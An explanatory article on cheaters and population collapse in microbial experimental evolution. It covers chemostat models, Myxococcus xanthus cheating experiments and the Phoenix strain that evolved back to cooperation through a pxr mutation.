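# When cheaters take over and the population collapses: evidence from experimental evolution

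## How selection can favour a type that ruins its own population

In evolutionary biology, a tragedy of the commons occurs when competition between individuals reduces a resource they all use, leaving the whole group worse off. The name comes from a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin about herders on a shared pasture. Each herder gains from adding another animal, but all of them share the loss of grass, and overgrazing eventually destroys the pasture. The same can happen among organisms that cannot plan. A bacterium that stops making a shared enzyme saves energy, still feeds on what its neighbours' enzyme releases, and leaves more descendants than they do. If those descendants take over, too few cells make the enzyme, and some laboratory populations have gone extinct as a result.

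Most of the evidence comes from experimental evolution, in which researchers keep fast-dividing organisms under controlled conditions for many generations and record which types spread. Microbes suit this method because the experimenter can set the population size and the environment, and can preserve samples from every stage for later comparison (Allen and Nowak 2013, *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*).

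### Public goods, cooperators and cheaters

A public good is something that one individual spends resources to make and that others can use. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, give the usual bacterial examples: siderophores, which are molecules that scavenge iron; proteases, which are enzymes that break down protein; and rhamnolipids, which help cells move. The signals bacteria use to coordinate this production can be public goods too. Unlike Hardin's pasture, which was there before the herders came, public goods of this kind exist only as long as some individuals keep making them.

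A trait counts as cooperative only if natural selection favours it at least partly because it benefits others. West and Griffin use elephant dung to show what this definition excludes. Dung beetles depend on the dung, but nobody supposes that elephants evolved to feed beetles, so producing it is not cooperation.

A cooperator is a strain that produces the public good. A cheater is a strain that produces little or none of it and outgrows cooperators when mixed with them. A strain that makes none of the good but also grows poorly in the mixture is defective rather than a cheater. West and Griffin describe the standard test, which compares two strains that are genetically identical except that only one makes the good. The strains are grown both separately and together. If the good is public, the producer grows better when each strain is alone, and the non-producer grows better in the mixture.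 The test only works in an environment where the good is needed. In a flask full of free iron, for example, a siderophore brings no benefit, so the test could not show whether it is a public good.

An obligate cheater cannot survive or reproduce under the test conditions without cooperators, though it may grow alone under other conditions. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) worked with a mutant of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that barely grows by itself on gelatin, a protein that cells must digest outside their walls. They had first raised the same mutant in a rich broth without trouble. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues note in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* that obligate cheaters readily appear and increase in laboratory populations of two well-studied microbes whose cells gather into multicellular bodies, the bacterium *Myxococcus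 xanthus* and the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*.

The similar-sounding term "obligate defector" means something else. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, use it for a strain that lacks working genes for the cooperative trait. Such a strain never contributes, but only a severely defective one might need cooperators to avoid extinction.

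### Batch transfer and continuous culture

In batch transfer, the experimenter grows cells in a flask with a fixed amount of food for some hours or days, moves a small portion into fresh medium, discards the rest, and repeats the cycle. If the portion is a tenth, the population must multiply tenfold, a little over three doublings, between transfers to maintain its size.

Continuous culture replaces the cycle with a steady flow. In a chemostat, a pump feeds fresh medium into a stirred vessel while culture flows out, carrying cells with it. The dilution rate is the flow per hour divided by the volume of the culture. Lynn and colleagues pumped 12 millilitres an hour through a 100-millilitre culture, a dilution rate of 0.12 per hour. At that rate, cells must double every 5.8 hours to replace the ones that wash out, and a population that grows more slowly will disappear from the vessel.

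Dilution turns poor growth into extinction. Lynn and colleagues observe that in a single undiluted flask, cheaters can bring growth to a halt but do not eliminate the population, because the cells that have stopped dividing remain in the flask. In their mathematical model, mixed cultures always washed out under continuous dilution and never without it. Much of the standard equipment therefore cannot produce a collapse, which is part of the reason few experiments have recorded one.

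### Relative and absolute fitness

Absolute fitness is how much a type multiplies in total, which determines whether its numbers grow or shrink. Relative fitness is how fast one type multiplies compared with another in the same population. Lynn and colleagues calculate absolute fitness as the natural logarithm of final density over initial density. They then calculate relative fitness by dividing the cheater's absolute fitness by the cooperator's, so a value above 1 means that the cheater is gaining share. Schaal and colleagues instead subtract one logarithm from the other and count a value above zero as cheating, regardless of how much the mixed population grows as a whole.

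Selection within a population acts on relative fitness. West and Griffin's test is whether the ability to exploit cooperators lets a cheater increase in frequency, which does not take population size into account.

The point is easiest to see in the equations that Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, wrote for a chemostat with both types in it. Let X₁ be the density of cooperators and X₂ that of cheaters. Let F be the growth rate that the digested food allows, D the dilution rate, and q the fraction of its food that a cooperator puts into its own growth, the rest going into the enzyme. Then

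dX₁/dt = X₁(qF − D)

dX₂/dt = X₂(F − D)

The cooperator's growth rate per cell minus the cheater's is −(1 − q)F, since D cancels. This difference is negative whenever there is food, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters can only fall. Dilution does not affect which type gains share, because it removes both at the same rate. It does affect whether either survives, since a type increases only while its growth term exceeds D. F depends on digested food, which only the cooperators' enzyme supplies.

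Schuster and colleagues proved that a culture that starts with any cheaters eventually loses both types. Under suitable conditions, cooperators alone can persist indefinitely, provided that they start with at least a little enzyme or digested food. The proof assumes that the culture is perfectly mixed and that the two strains differ only in the burden of making the enzyme. Real populations often break both assumptions, so the theorem is better treated as a baseline than as a forecast.

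A cheater's advantage in a mixed culture is therefore weak evidence that the population will crash. Lynn and colleagues complain that researchers nonetheless commonly infer a crash from the cheater's higher relative fitness, though very few have observed one.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let c be the fraction of cooperators in a culture. In each cycle, cooperators multiply by 20c and cheaters by 30c, and then the experimenter dilutes the culture tenfold. Both factors depend on c because both strains live on what the cooperators make. The cheaters' factor is 50% larger because they put no resources into making it. These cheaters are obligate, meaning that they do not grow without cooperators. Cooperators alone would multiply by 20 before the tenfold dilution, so their population would double every cycle.

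Start with a million cells, nine cooperators to every cheater. The odds of cooperator to cheater fall by a factor of 30c/20c, which is 1.5, in every cycle and at every value of c: 9, 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 and so on. The population as a whole multiplies by

c × 2c + (1 − c) × 3c = c(3 − c)

and this stays above 1 until c drops below about 0.38.

| Cycles completed | Odds, cooperator to cheater | Cooperator fraction c | Cooperators (millions) | Cheaters (millions) | All cells (millions) |
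|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 0.69 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 6.46 | 3.64 | 10.10 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 8.97 | 11.36 | 20.33 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 7.92 | 15.04 | 22.96 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 5.47 | 15.57 | 21.03 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 6.91 | 7.98 |
| 13 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.154 | 0.161 |

Cell counts alone would show no problem for the first seven cycles, because the total population keeps growing. In the first cycle it multiplies by 1.89, only slightly less than the 2 that cooperators would manage alone. The cooperators' numbers start to fall in the seventh cycle, because below c = 0.5 they no longer replace the cells that dilution removes. By the end of that cycle c has fallen below 0.38, and the total shrinks from then on. Cheaters still increase slightly in the eighth cycle, then decline from the ninth. Their share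 rises throughout, even as their numbers fall, because the cooperators are disappearing faster. By the eighteenth cycle the calculated population is less than one cell.

On the scale that Schaal and colleagues use, the cheater's relative fitness is the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.18, in each of those cycles. This includes both the first, when the population nearly doubles, and the thirteenth, when it loses four fifths of its cells.

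The example leaves out limits on growth. In a real flask, food and space run out, so growth would level off well before 23 million. The example also holds the cheater's advantage constant, but in real cultures that advantage often changes as cooperators become scarce.

### Fixation and collapse are different events

A population can collapse before cheaters reach fixation, the state in which one type makes up the whole population. In the invented example, after thirteen cycles the culture has lost more than 99 percent of its peak numbers but still contains about 7,000 cooperators.

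Lynn and colleagues found the same in live bacteria. Three of their four mixed cultures fell below the limit of detection, and in those three the cheaters levelled off at about 80 percent. They attribute this to quorum sensing, the system by which these bacteria switch on enzyme production only when a chemical signal shows that enough producers are near. Once cooperators become sparse, they stop making the enzyme and so stop spending resources on it. The cheaters' advantage then disappears, and both types wash out at almost the same rate.

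Cheaters can also become very common without the population crashing. Allen and Nowak discuss a yeast experiment by Sanchez and Gore in which the mixture settled at fewer than 10 percent cooperators, with a population density not much below what cooperators reach alone. A single measurement of 90 percent cheaters is therefore weak evidence that a population is about to fail. It also matters whether the remaining cooperators supply enough to sustain the population, and whether their share is still dropping.

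A selfish type can completely take over a population without threatening its survival. Schuster and colleagues cite a chemostat experiment in which yeast cells that ferment glucose quickly but wastefully displaced all the cells that respire it slowly but efficiently. The population became less efficient, but the fermenters had never depended on the respiring cells, which made nothing for them to use. The fermenters are therefore not cheaters in the sense defined above.

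### Component and collapsing tragedies

Rankin, Bargum and Kokko proposed names for the two outcomes in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (2007). In a component tragedy, selfish competition lowers the group's output but the population persists. In a collapsing tragedy, the shared resource disappears, and the population dies out if that resource was essential. Microbiologists mostly use "collapsing tragedy" more narrowly, to mean the extinction of the whole population through the spread of cheaters.

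The same trait can make a group collapse or only leave it worse off, as Rankin and colleagues illustrate with bees. If Cape honey bee workers give up helping and reproduce for themselves, the colony collapses. In *Melipona* bees, more individuals become queens than is best for the colony, but not all of them do. The colony survives, though it does less well than it could. Rankin and colleagues suggest measuring a tragedy by how far a group falls short of what it would achieve if all its members had the same interests.

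The word "essential" in their definition matters, as infections of the human lung show. In patients with cystic fibrosis, West and Griffin report, *P. aeruginosa* gradually loses the ability to make siderophores, apparently because cheaters that still absorb other cells' siderophores displace the producers. Once production is gone, the bacteria also lose the machinery for absorbing siderophores. They then rely more on a different system, which takes iron from haem, the iron-carrying molecule in blood, through a receptor on the cell's own surface. This system seems to be less efficient than siderophores, but other cells cannot exploit it. The population survives the complete loss of the public good because it has this private substitute. Many laboratory experiments deliberately remove such substitutes, for instance by offering a single food that only the public good can unlock, which makes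 collapse more likely in the flask than it may be elsewhere.

In the extreme case, called evolutionary suicide, natural selection within a population favours a trait that drives the population extinct. Rankin (2007) examined this with a model in *Resolving the tragedy of the commons*. Field biologists seldom see it because, as Rankin and colleagues remark, a tragedy of the commons that ends in collapse tends to destroy what is being studied. A declining population may still escape extinction through evolutionary rescue, in which a genetic change that lets the population grow again spreads through it.

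## Myxococcus: one experiment with four different endings

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a rod-shaped soil bacterium that preys on fungi and other bacteria. Its life cycle has two stages, which depend on the food supply (Kroos et al., 2025, *Milestones in the development of Myxococcus xanthus as a model multicellular bacterium*). While food lasts, the cells grow and divide. When it runs out, tens of thousands of them crawl together into a mound called a fruiting body. Only a small minority turn into spores, the round, dormant cells that keep the population alive through starvation. The others die or remain rods. Once food returns, the spores germinate and growth resumes.

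The cells can grow in laboratory broth without this cooperation, but they need it to form more than a few spores. A strain that has lost the ability to cooperate can therefore grow to large numbers in the broth and still leave almost no spores once the broth is gone.

### Signals, and mutants that do not send them

Starving cells exchange several chemical signals before they build a mound. The A-signal diffuses away from the cell that releases it, while the C-signal passes only between cells that are close together, and they may have to touch. Biologists still disagree about what the C-signal is made of. *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* (Hoang, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) describes two models. In one, an enzyme cuts a fragment from a protein called CsgA at the cell surface, and neighbouring cells detect the fragment. In the other,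 the intact protein releases fatty molecules from the cell's inner membrane. Either way, a mutant without a working *csgA* gene is deficient in C-signalling, and a group of only these mutants builds no mounds and forms no spores.

The signal is the public good here, because a mutant that cannot send it can still respond to it. Gregory Velicer, who helped discover cheating in this species, explained in an announcement carried by Newswise that some mutants recover the ability to form spores, to varying degrees, when mixed with cooperators. Cheaters are the mutants that then form spores even better than the cooperators do.

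Their advantage can be large. In one test from *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, a cheater that made up 1% of the starving cells produced about 25% of the spores. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators rose from 1:99 to about 1:3, so each cheater cell left about 33 times as many spores as each cooperator cell. In the earlier invented example, the cheaters gained by a factor of only 1.5 per cycle. Hoang and colleagues list earlier experiments in which *csgA* mutants, mixed equally with cooperators, made anywhere from the same number of spores as the cooperators to about 380 times as many.

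To see when the mutants gain, Hoang and colleagues gave the two strains different fluorescent colours and followed them under a microscope as they starved. When cooperators outnumbered mutants by at least two to one, more of the mutants were still alive after 18 hours, before most mounds had formed. Later, inside the mounds, the mutants turned into spores at a higher rate, while the cooperators disappeared faster, by bursting or crawling out. The reason is unknown, but the mutants respond abnormally to starvation in several ways. The energy they save by not making the signal, which is the usual explanation for a cheater's advantage, may therefore contribute little to their gain.

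### Five cycles of growth and starvation

Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, tested what happens when cheaters and cooperators go through this life cycle together five times. They mixed each of three genetically distinct cheaters separately with the same cooperator, at 1% cheaters to 99% cooperators. Each cycle consisted of growth in nutrient-rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar plates.

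Velicer's laboratory now calls the experiment MyxoEE-2, and its page of that name gives two aims. One was to find out whether cheaters and cooperators would coexist because each does better when rare. The other was to see whether different cheaters, starting at the same frequency, would affect the cooperator and the total population differently.

The Myxococcus experiment had four different outcomes. In the mildest, cheaters persisted and the total population hardly changed. In the second, the population crashed severely, but cheaters persisted. In the third, the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived. In the fourth, the whole population went extinct, which is a collapsing tragedy in the strict sense.

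The *csgA* mutant fits the mildest of the four outcomes. Hoang and colleagues report that it cheated in the first cycle and then remained a minority for the other four cycles, with little further change. The other three outcomes belong to the two remaining cheaters, so at least one of them must have ended differently in populations that began alike. One cheater also mutated into a new cooperator, named Phoenix, which displaced the original cooperator.

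The laboratory attributes the loss of cheaters to "cheating load", the fall in a population's average level of cooperation that cheaters cause. The third outcome is odd because the cheaters' success destroyed them but spared the strain they were exploiting. The experiment ran for only five cycles of starvation, so it cannot show whether the cheaters that "persisted" would have lasted much longer.

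### Why a crash can remove the cheaters first

While cheaters are rare, nearly all of them have cooperators as neighbours, and they leave more spores per cell than cooperators do. With the 33-fold advantage calculated above, one round of starvation raises their share from 1% to 25%. Both types then multiply in the broth, where neither needs the signal, and the population returns to full density with a quarter of its cells unable to signal. If the advantage held and both types grew equally well, cheaters would make up 92% of the spores after the next starvation. The population would regrow in broth, but only one cell in twelve could signal when the third starvation began. Few cells of either type would then receive enough signal to form spores, and the population would crash.

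The advantage does not hold, though, as the mixtures that Hoang and colleagues starved at five different ratios show for the *csgA* mutant.

| Mutants among the starting cells | Mounds | Spores | When the mutants gained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Normal | Many | Before mounds formed and during sporulation |
| 33% | Normal | Many | Before mounds formed and during sporulation |
| 50% | Normal | Many | During sporulation only |
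| 67% | Few | Very few | Never |
| 80% | None | None | Never |

At 67%, mutants no longer gained share and instead made up a smaller share of the cells in the few mounds than in the starting mixture. Unlike two mutants, two cooperators that happen to lie side by side can still signal to each other.

Development fails so abruptly because C-signalling normally reinforces itself. Rods that line up with their neighbours exchange the signal more efficiently, and the signal guides more rods into line. The signal also switches on genes that control its own production. Mutants appear to interrupt both processes, so beyond a certain proportion of mutants, mounds stop forming rather than just getting smaller.

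If the cooperators then leave a few spores and the cheaters leave none, the next batch of broth contains only cooperators, and the population recovers. If neither type leaves any spores, the population goes extinct.

Chance matters a great deal when so few spores survive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crash leaves an average of three cooperator spores and one cheater spore, and that cells survive or die independently. Both types would survive in about 60% of crashes and cooperators alone in about 35%. In the remaining 5%, no cooperator would survive. Any cheaters left in those populations could still grow in the broth, but as obligate cheaters they would die out at the next starvation. Out of twenty identically prepared flasks, we would expect about twelve to keep both types, seven to lose their cheaters and one to go extinct. These are the three harsher outcomes that Fiegna and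 Velicer saw, and in this example they all arise from the same starting mixture.

Whether a cheater causes a crash depends on whether its share of the population stops rising before the signal runs short, not on chance. If it stops in time, the population can tolerate the cheater, but if it is still rising when there are barely enough signalling cells, the next round takes it beyond what the population can tolerate.

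The 2024 measurements suggest that a population with cheaters may be close to collapse. In all three mixtures where the mutants cheated, the ratio of mutants to cooperators among the spores was about four times the starting ratio. If both types grew equally well between rounds, a population that began with 20% mutants would therefore reach 50% after one round and 80% after two. At 80%, development fails completely. Yet the *csgA* mutant in the 2003 experiment remained a minority throughout. The two results may not be directly comparable. Hoang and colleagues starved their cells under a layer of liquid and counted them by shape near the bottom of the mounds, rather than following them through repeated cycles.

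Hoang and colleagues use their results to propose that evolution favoured short-range signals over diffusible ones because short-range signals restrict cheating, and they extend the idea to the evolution of animals. The evidence for this is thin. They did not run the same mixtures with a mutant that lacks the diffusible A-signal, a comparison they recommend for future work. They also mention two cheaters from liquid culture that likewise do worse as they become common, so the restriction may not be peculiar to *csgA* mutants. The restriction also protects the cooperators poorly, because they make hardly any spores themselves at the ratios where the mutants cannot cheat.

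### Cheating on close relatives only

The 2003 experiment paired each cheater with a cooperator it could exploit, but in soil a cheater would meet many other strains. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022) asked how many of these strains a cheater can exploit. They called this its "cheating range", by analogy with the range of hosts a parasite can infect.

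Researchers mixed a *csgA* mutant with a laboratory cooperator nearly identical to the mutant's parent and, separately, with each of 23 strains collected from soils around the world. The mutant made up 1% of the cells in each mixture. It cheated on the laboratory cooperator but on none of the wild strains, and in the mixtures with wild strains it left almost no spores or none that could be detected.

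When the researchers replaced the mutant with a cooperator from the same laboratory lineage, it also left no detectable spores among the wild strains, so the wild strains did not need a defence aimed at cheaters. Wild strains of this species often attack one another with toxins. The strain in the minority almost always loses, and a new cheater is always in the minority when it first arrives among other strains.

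Tens of thousands of mutations probably separate the wild strains from the laboratory ones, but far fewer can be enough to prevent cheating. Schaal, Yu and colleagues also tested the mutant against nine descendants of the laboratory cooperator, each with at most 20 new mutations. These had evolved on nutrient-rich agar, where fruiting bodies do not form, and had never been exposed to a cheater. The mutant failed to cheat on two of them, which each differed from the ancestor by only ten mutations. Its fitness against most of the other seven did not differ significantly from its fitness against the ancestor. But its estimated fitness was lower against eight of the nine than against the ancestor, which is unlikely to be coincidence (p = 0.02).

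A single mutation may do the same. The cheater that made 25% of the spores from 1% of the cells lost that advantage when the cooperator carried a mutation in *rpoB*, a gene for part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Hoang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cooperators that developed alongside equal numbers of *csgA* cheaters evolved ways to suppress them within 20 cycles.

Schaal, Yu and colleagues then tested whether breaking *csgA* would turn a wild strain into a cheater by disrupting the gene at the same point in four wild strains. On their own, the mutants made at most about 1% as many spores as their parents. When mixed with their parents, all four recovered, but none had a significant advantage, so they were defective but not cheaters. The same disruption did not significantly reduce spore production in the laboratory strain. With four replicates per mixture, the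 experiment could have missed a small advantage, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as those seen in laboratory cheaters.

### Well-fed cells and hungry ones

Cheating also depends on what the cells ate before they starved. In their 2024 experiments, Schaal and colleagues grew a cooperator strain and two cheater strains separately for four days, in either rich broth or poor broth with a tenth as much digested protein. They mixed one cheater cell with every nine cooperators, in every combination of diets, and left the mixtures to starve.

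Both cheaters came from populations that had spent 1,000 generations in rich broth, and both had cheated in earlier studies. They cheated again when both cheater and cooperator had been grown in rich broth. One failed to cheat whenever the cooperator had been grown in poor broth, while the other failed only when both strains had been. Diet made no detectable difference to how many spores any strain produced alone, so the effect must come from how the strains interact. Poorly fed cooperators might send less signal, for example, or poorly fed cheaters might respond to it more slowly, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

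Each combination had only four replicates. The researchers detected no cheating when a well-fed cheater of the first type was paired with a poorly fed cooperator, but the drop in cheating from the well-fed pairing was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment covered only one round of starvation, so it does not show that a poor diet would prevent a population crash.

The 2003 result may have depended on diet. Fiegna and Velicer grew their mixtures in rich broth before every starvation, and in the 2024 experiment both cheaters clearly did well only when both partners had been grown in rich broth. In soil, bacteria that run out of prey may already have been eating poorly for some time. The effect of diet differs between species, though. Schaal and colleagues point to work on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in which richer medium reduced the cheaters' advantage, although those cells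 were feeding and cooperating at the same time.

### Could a population in soil collapse?

Cheaters exist outside the laboratory. La Fortezza and Velicer (2021), in *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution*, describe single fruiting bodies from nature whose members differ in how many spores they make alone. Some members are severely defective and form spores only with help from the others, and some of these cheat. These mixed groups show that cheaters can arise and persist in the wild without destroying every group they enter. The number of groups they have destroyed is unknown because those groups left nothing to sample.

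A local collapse is therefore plausible. If a cheater arises within a patch of near-identical cells, it can exploit all of its neighbours, much as it can in the flask. The collapse of a whole region is much less plausible. Soil populations form a fine patchwork of strains that attack one another, so a cheater that has taken over one patch would usually be unable to exploit the next. If it ruined its own patch, cooperators from elsewhere could move in.

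In the 2003 experiment, by contrast, every population was well mixed and had no neighbours. Cells in soil form many separate fruiting bodies, some of which may contain no cheaters. *Spontaneous nongenetic variation of group size creates cheater-free groups of social microbes* investigates one way this could happen, in which a few identical cells start a new group. Such a bottleneck would leave some groups free of cheaters even when cheaters are common in the whole population.

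Even a crash observed in soil would not prove that cheating caused it. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) starved nine wild strains in every possible pair. All nine formed spores well on their own. In most pairs, each strain harmed the other and the total number of spores fell, in some cases to zero, even though neither strain was a cheater. To attribute a crash to cheating, a researcher would have to recover the strains from before the crash and test them both alone and together.

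## A Myxococcus cheater that became a cooperator

During the five-cycle experiment, a cheater unexpectedly evolved into a cooperator called Phoenix. Fiegna, Yu, Kadam and Velicer described the strain in *Evolution of an obligate social cheater to a superior cooperator* (2006).

### From cooperator to cheater and back

The lineage begins with a laboratory cooperator called GJV1. Researchers kept its descendants for many generations in nutrient-rich liquid, where cells never starve and so never need spores. One descendant acquired 14 mutations there (Chen, Velicer and Yu, 2017, *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*) and could no longer develop properly on its own. Its name, OC, stands for "obligate cheater".

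Social abilities often decay under these conditions, because selection does not preserve an ability that cells never use. In *Rescue of Social Motility Lost during Evolution of Myxococcus xanthus in an Asocial Environment*, Velicer, Lenski and Kroos (2002) examined 12 populations after 1,000 generations in liquid culture. All 12 had lost some or all of their social motility, one of the ways these cells move.

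OC is a very effective cheater. In fruiting bodies that contain both strains, it produces up to 100 times as many spores as GJV1, but it produces far fewer when each strain starves alone. These findings come from *An sRNA controls a bacterium's social life* (2010), an announcement from Indiana University, where Velicer then worked. If the hundredfold advantage is per cell and stays constant, two rounds of starvation could take OC from 1% of the cells to 99% of the spores. Mixtures of the two strains did crash to low numbers once OC had become common.

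Phoenix emerged from OC after one of these crashes. The mutation may have occurred somewhat earlier, since a single mutant among millions of cells would go unnoticed.

### Tracing the recovery to one mutation

To find out what had changed, Velicer, Raddatz and colleagues sequenced the 9.14-million-base-pair Phoenix genome (*Comprehensive mutation identification in an evolved bacterial cooperator and its cheating ancestor*, 2006). They used a fast method that was new at the time and read each position about 19 times on average. They also sequenced about 45% of the genome with the older capillary method and found no further mutations. According to the laboratory's *MyxoEE-2* page, the study was the first to use next-generation sequencing to study an evolutionary question.

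Phoenix differed from GJV1 by 15 mutations, each a change to a single letter of DNA. Fourteen of them dated from the earlier period in broth and were also present in OC, its cheating parent. Phoenix therefore recovered through one additional mutation, not by reversing the earlier ones.

Counting the mutations required some care, because the published reference genome contained seven errors and two laboratory stocks of the reference strain differed at five positions. Simply comparing Phoenix with the published sequence could have added as many as 12 false mutations to the 15 real ones.

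Sequencing had found a single difference between the two strains but might have missed others, so Yu tested the mutation directly and confirmed that it had caused Phoenix's recovery. The mutation lies in a gene called *pxr*. Deleting the whole gene had a similar effect (Yu, Yuan and Velicer, 2010, *Adaptive evolution of an sRNA that controls Myxococcus development*). Chen and colleagues later took OC cells that made many spores because they lacked *pxr*, and gave them back a working copy of the gene. Spore production fell below the limit of detection.

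### Phoenix against its ancestors

Phoenix outcompeted both OC and GJV1, the original cooperator, in mixed cultures. Even alone, it made about eight times as many spores as GJV1. OC, which had exploited GJV1, could not exploit Phoenix.

This changed the direction of selection in the population. OC gains share against GJV1 even though it cannot get the population through starvation, but it loses share to Phoenix, which can. The same type then has the higher relative and absolute fitness, so cooperation can spread without special protection, such as separate groups or a way to exclude cheaters.

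It is less clear why OC loses its advantage against Phoenix. It may be because the two strains are nearly identical. OC's advantage over GJV1 must come from some of the 14 mutations, and Phoenix has all 14. If Phoenix retains this advantage, that would help to explain both why it beats GJV1 and why OC gains nothing against it. The tests by Schaal, Yu and colleagues showed that resistance of this kind need not be an adaptation to cheating.

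The laboratory describes Phoenix as "resistant to cheating", but the evidence it gives concerns OC. A cheater that works differently, such as the *csgA* mutant, might still be able to exploit Phoenix.

### A block that would not lift

The *pxr* gene produces a small RNA, also called Pxr. Small RNAs control other genes, often by binding to their messenger RNAs, which carry the instructions for making proteins. Yu and colleagues found that Pxr prevents well-fed cells from starting to build a fruiting body. This is useful because most of the cells that take part never become spores, so a population that started too early would lose cells while it still had food.

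The cell makes Pxr in a long form and then appears to trim it into a short form, which blocks development. When food runs out, the short form quickly disappears and development can begin. *A conserved stem of the Myxococcus xanthus sRNA Pxr controls sRNA accumulation* (2017) notes that the long form remains abundant throughout, which is one reason to think it is not the active form.

Cossey, Velicer and Yu (2023), in *Ribonuclease D Processes a Small RNA Regulator of Multicellular Development in Myxobacteria*, report that OC still has high levels of the short form for up to 24 hours of starvation. The block on development stays in place even though the cells have run out of food.

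The Phoenix mutation replaces a C with an A in the first loop of the folded Pxr molecule. Phoenix still makes the short form, but the altered version no longer blocks anything.

| Strain | Short form of Pxr during starvation | Development when the strain is alone |
|---|---|---|
| GJV1, the original cooperator | Disappears quickly | Starts when food runs out |
| OC, the cheater | Stays at high levels | Fails |
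| Phoenix | Present but inactive | Succeeds, with about eight times GJV1's spores |
| GJV1 with *pxr* deleted | Absent | Starts even when food is abundant |

As the last row shows, an otherwise normal cooperator without Pxr builds fruiting bodies and makes many spores even when food is plentiful, which the block normally prevents.

Accounts of OC's original defect do not fully agree. The laboratory's page describes the cheaters in the five-cycle experiment as poor at making the signals needed for development, while the university announcement describes OC as poor at responding to a signal that would normally lift the block. OC must have some ability to respond to signals, though, because it makes plenty of spores when cooperators are present.

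### How many mutations lead back?

Phoenix arose only once in the experiment, but other mutations can have the same effect. Yu, Kleiner and Velicer studied further cases in *Spontaneous reversions of an evolutionary trait loss* (2016). According to Cossey and colleagues, researchers had until then found such mutations only in *pxr* itself or in genes that control how the cell makes or trims Pxr. One of those genes, *pxrR*, is essential for making Pxr, and its partner *pxrK* may also help trim it.

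To look for other ways to restore development, the laboratory inserted pieces of foreign DNA at random into the OC genome. An insertion usually breaks the gene it lands in, so if OC cells with an insertion could form fruiting bodies, the broken gene had probably been inhibiting development. Insertions at four sites restored development.

One of the four insertions was in *rnd*, the gene for RNase D, an enzyme that bacteria use mainly to finish the transfer RNAs that help build proteins. When Cossey and colleagues moved the broken gene into fresh OC cells, those cells developed too, but adding a working copy made development fail again. They also tested whether the insertion had acted through the neighbouring gene, but cells with that gene broken still could not develop. They found that RNase D helps process Pxr, and a cooperator strain with a broken *rnd* gene had no detectable short form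 of Pxr.

OC can therefore regain cooperation through several different mutations, but all the known ones disable Pxr. This makes recovery easier than if OC had to rebuild a lost function, because a random mutation is much more likely to break a gene than to create a useful one.

Even so, the target is small. The *pxr* gene is 108 letters long, so only about one in 85,000 random single-letter mutations in the genome would fall inside it, and some of those would have no effect. Chen and colleagues reconstructed an ancestral version of *pxr* that differs from the modern *M. xanthus* gene at seven positions, and it blocked development just as well. The other genes in the pathway make the target larger, but how much larger depends on how many of their possible mutations disable Pxr.

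The screens were also designed to find successes. Searching a large collection of mutants for those that form fruiting bodies shows which routes back to cooperation exist, but not how often a declining population would follow one before it died out.

### What Phoenix does and does not prove

The case shows that an obligate cheater can escape both dependence on cooperators and extinction. As Velicer said in Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* (2006), "A defective social strategy need not be an evolutionary dead end." The case is also an example of evolutionary rescue, since a new mutation let a population recover from a crash.

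One recovery does not show that recovery is likely. Live Science reported that the entire population died out in most of the experiments that mixed cheaters with cooperators, and that Phoenix came from a single special case. The article is unreliable on some details (it confuses spores with fruiting bodies, for instance), and the university announcement describes crashes to low numbers rather than extinction. But both accounts describe collapse as the usual result and Phoenix as the exception.

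OC was also unusually easy to repair because it still had the genes needed to build a fruiting body and form spores, and one mutation let it use them. Many cheaters cannot be repaired this way. A *csgA* mutant, for example, lacks a working copy of a gene it needs for signalling, and disabling Pxr would not restore that gene. A single-letter change also cannot restore a long stretch of lost DNA. Whether a cheater can recover therefore depends on how it lost the ability to cooperate, which cannot be determined from its cheating alone.

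OC makes very few spores alone, so without the original cooperators it would have had little chance of surviving repeated starvation. *MyxoEE-2* therefore credits their cooperation with making the cheater's transformation possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that a restoring mutation occurs once in every ten billion cell divisions and that OC grows to a billion cells in each batch of broth. Each batch then has about a 10% chance of producing at least one restored cell. An OC population that leaves no spores gets only one batch. If cooperators help it through two rounds of starvation, it gets three, and the overall chance rises to about 26%. The chance of a lasting restoration would be lower, because a newly restored cell could die before multiplying.

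The life cycle also helped. OC can grow in broth without cooperators, so a few survivors of a crash can become a large population again before the next starvation, and every division is another chance for the right mutation. A cheater that needs cooperators in order to feed divides less and less as they disappear, so it produces fewer new mutations when one could save it.

### An old ability under new control

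Phoenix regained a form of cooperation, building fruiting bodies, that had evolved long before the experiment. OC's ancestors had this ability only 14 mutations earlier, and a single mutation could bring it back because the complicated parts already existed. The case therefore provides little evidence about how cooperation evolves in organisms that have never had it.

A different experiment from the same laboratory comes closer to addressing that question. Velicer and Yu saw another mutant form of *M. xanthus* evolve new ways to cooperate, as Discover reported. Phoenix had instead regained an old form of cooperation.

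Phoenix differs from GJV1, though. It makes more spores, outcompetes GJV1 and resists a cheater that GJV1 could not. Kadam and colleagues (2008) also reported that the recovery came with new patterns of gene activity. Phoenix regained an old trait but controls it in a new way, because the check that normally delays development no longer works.

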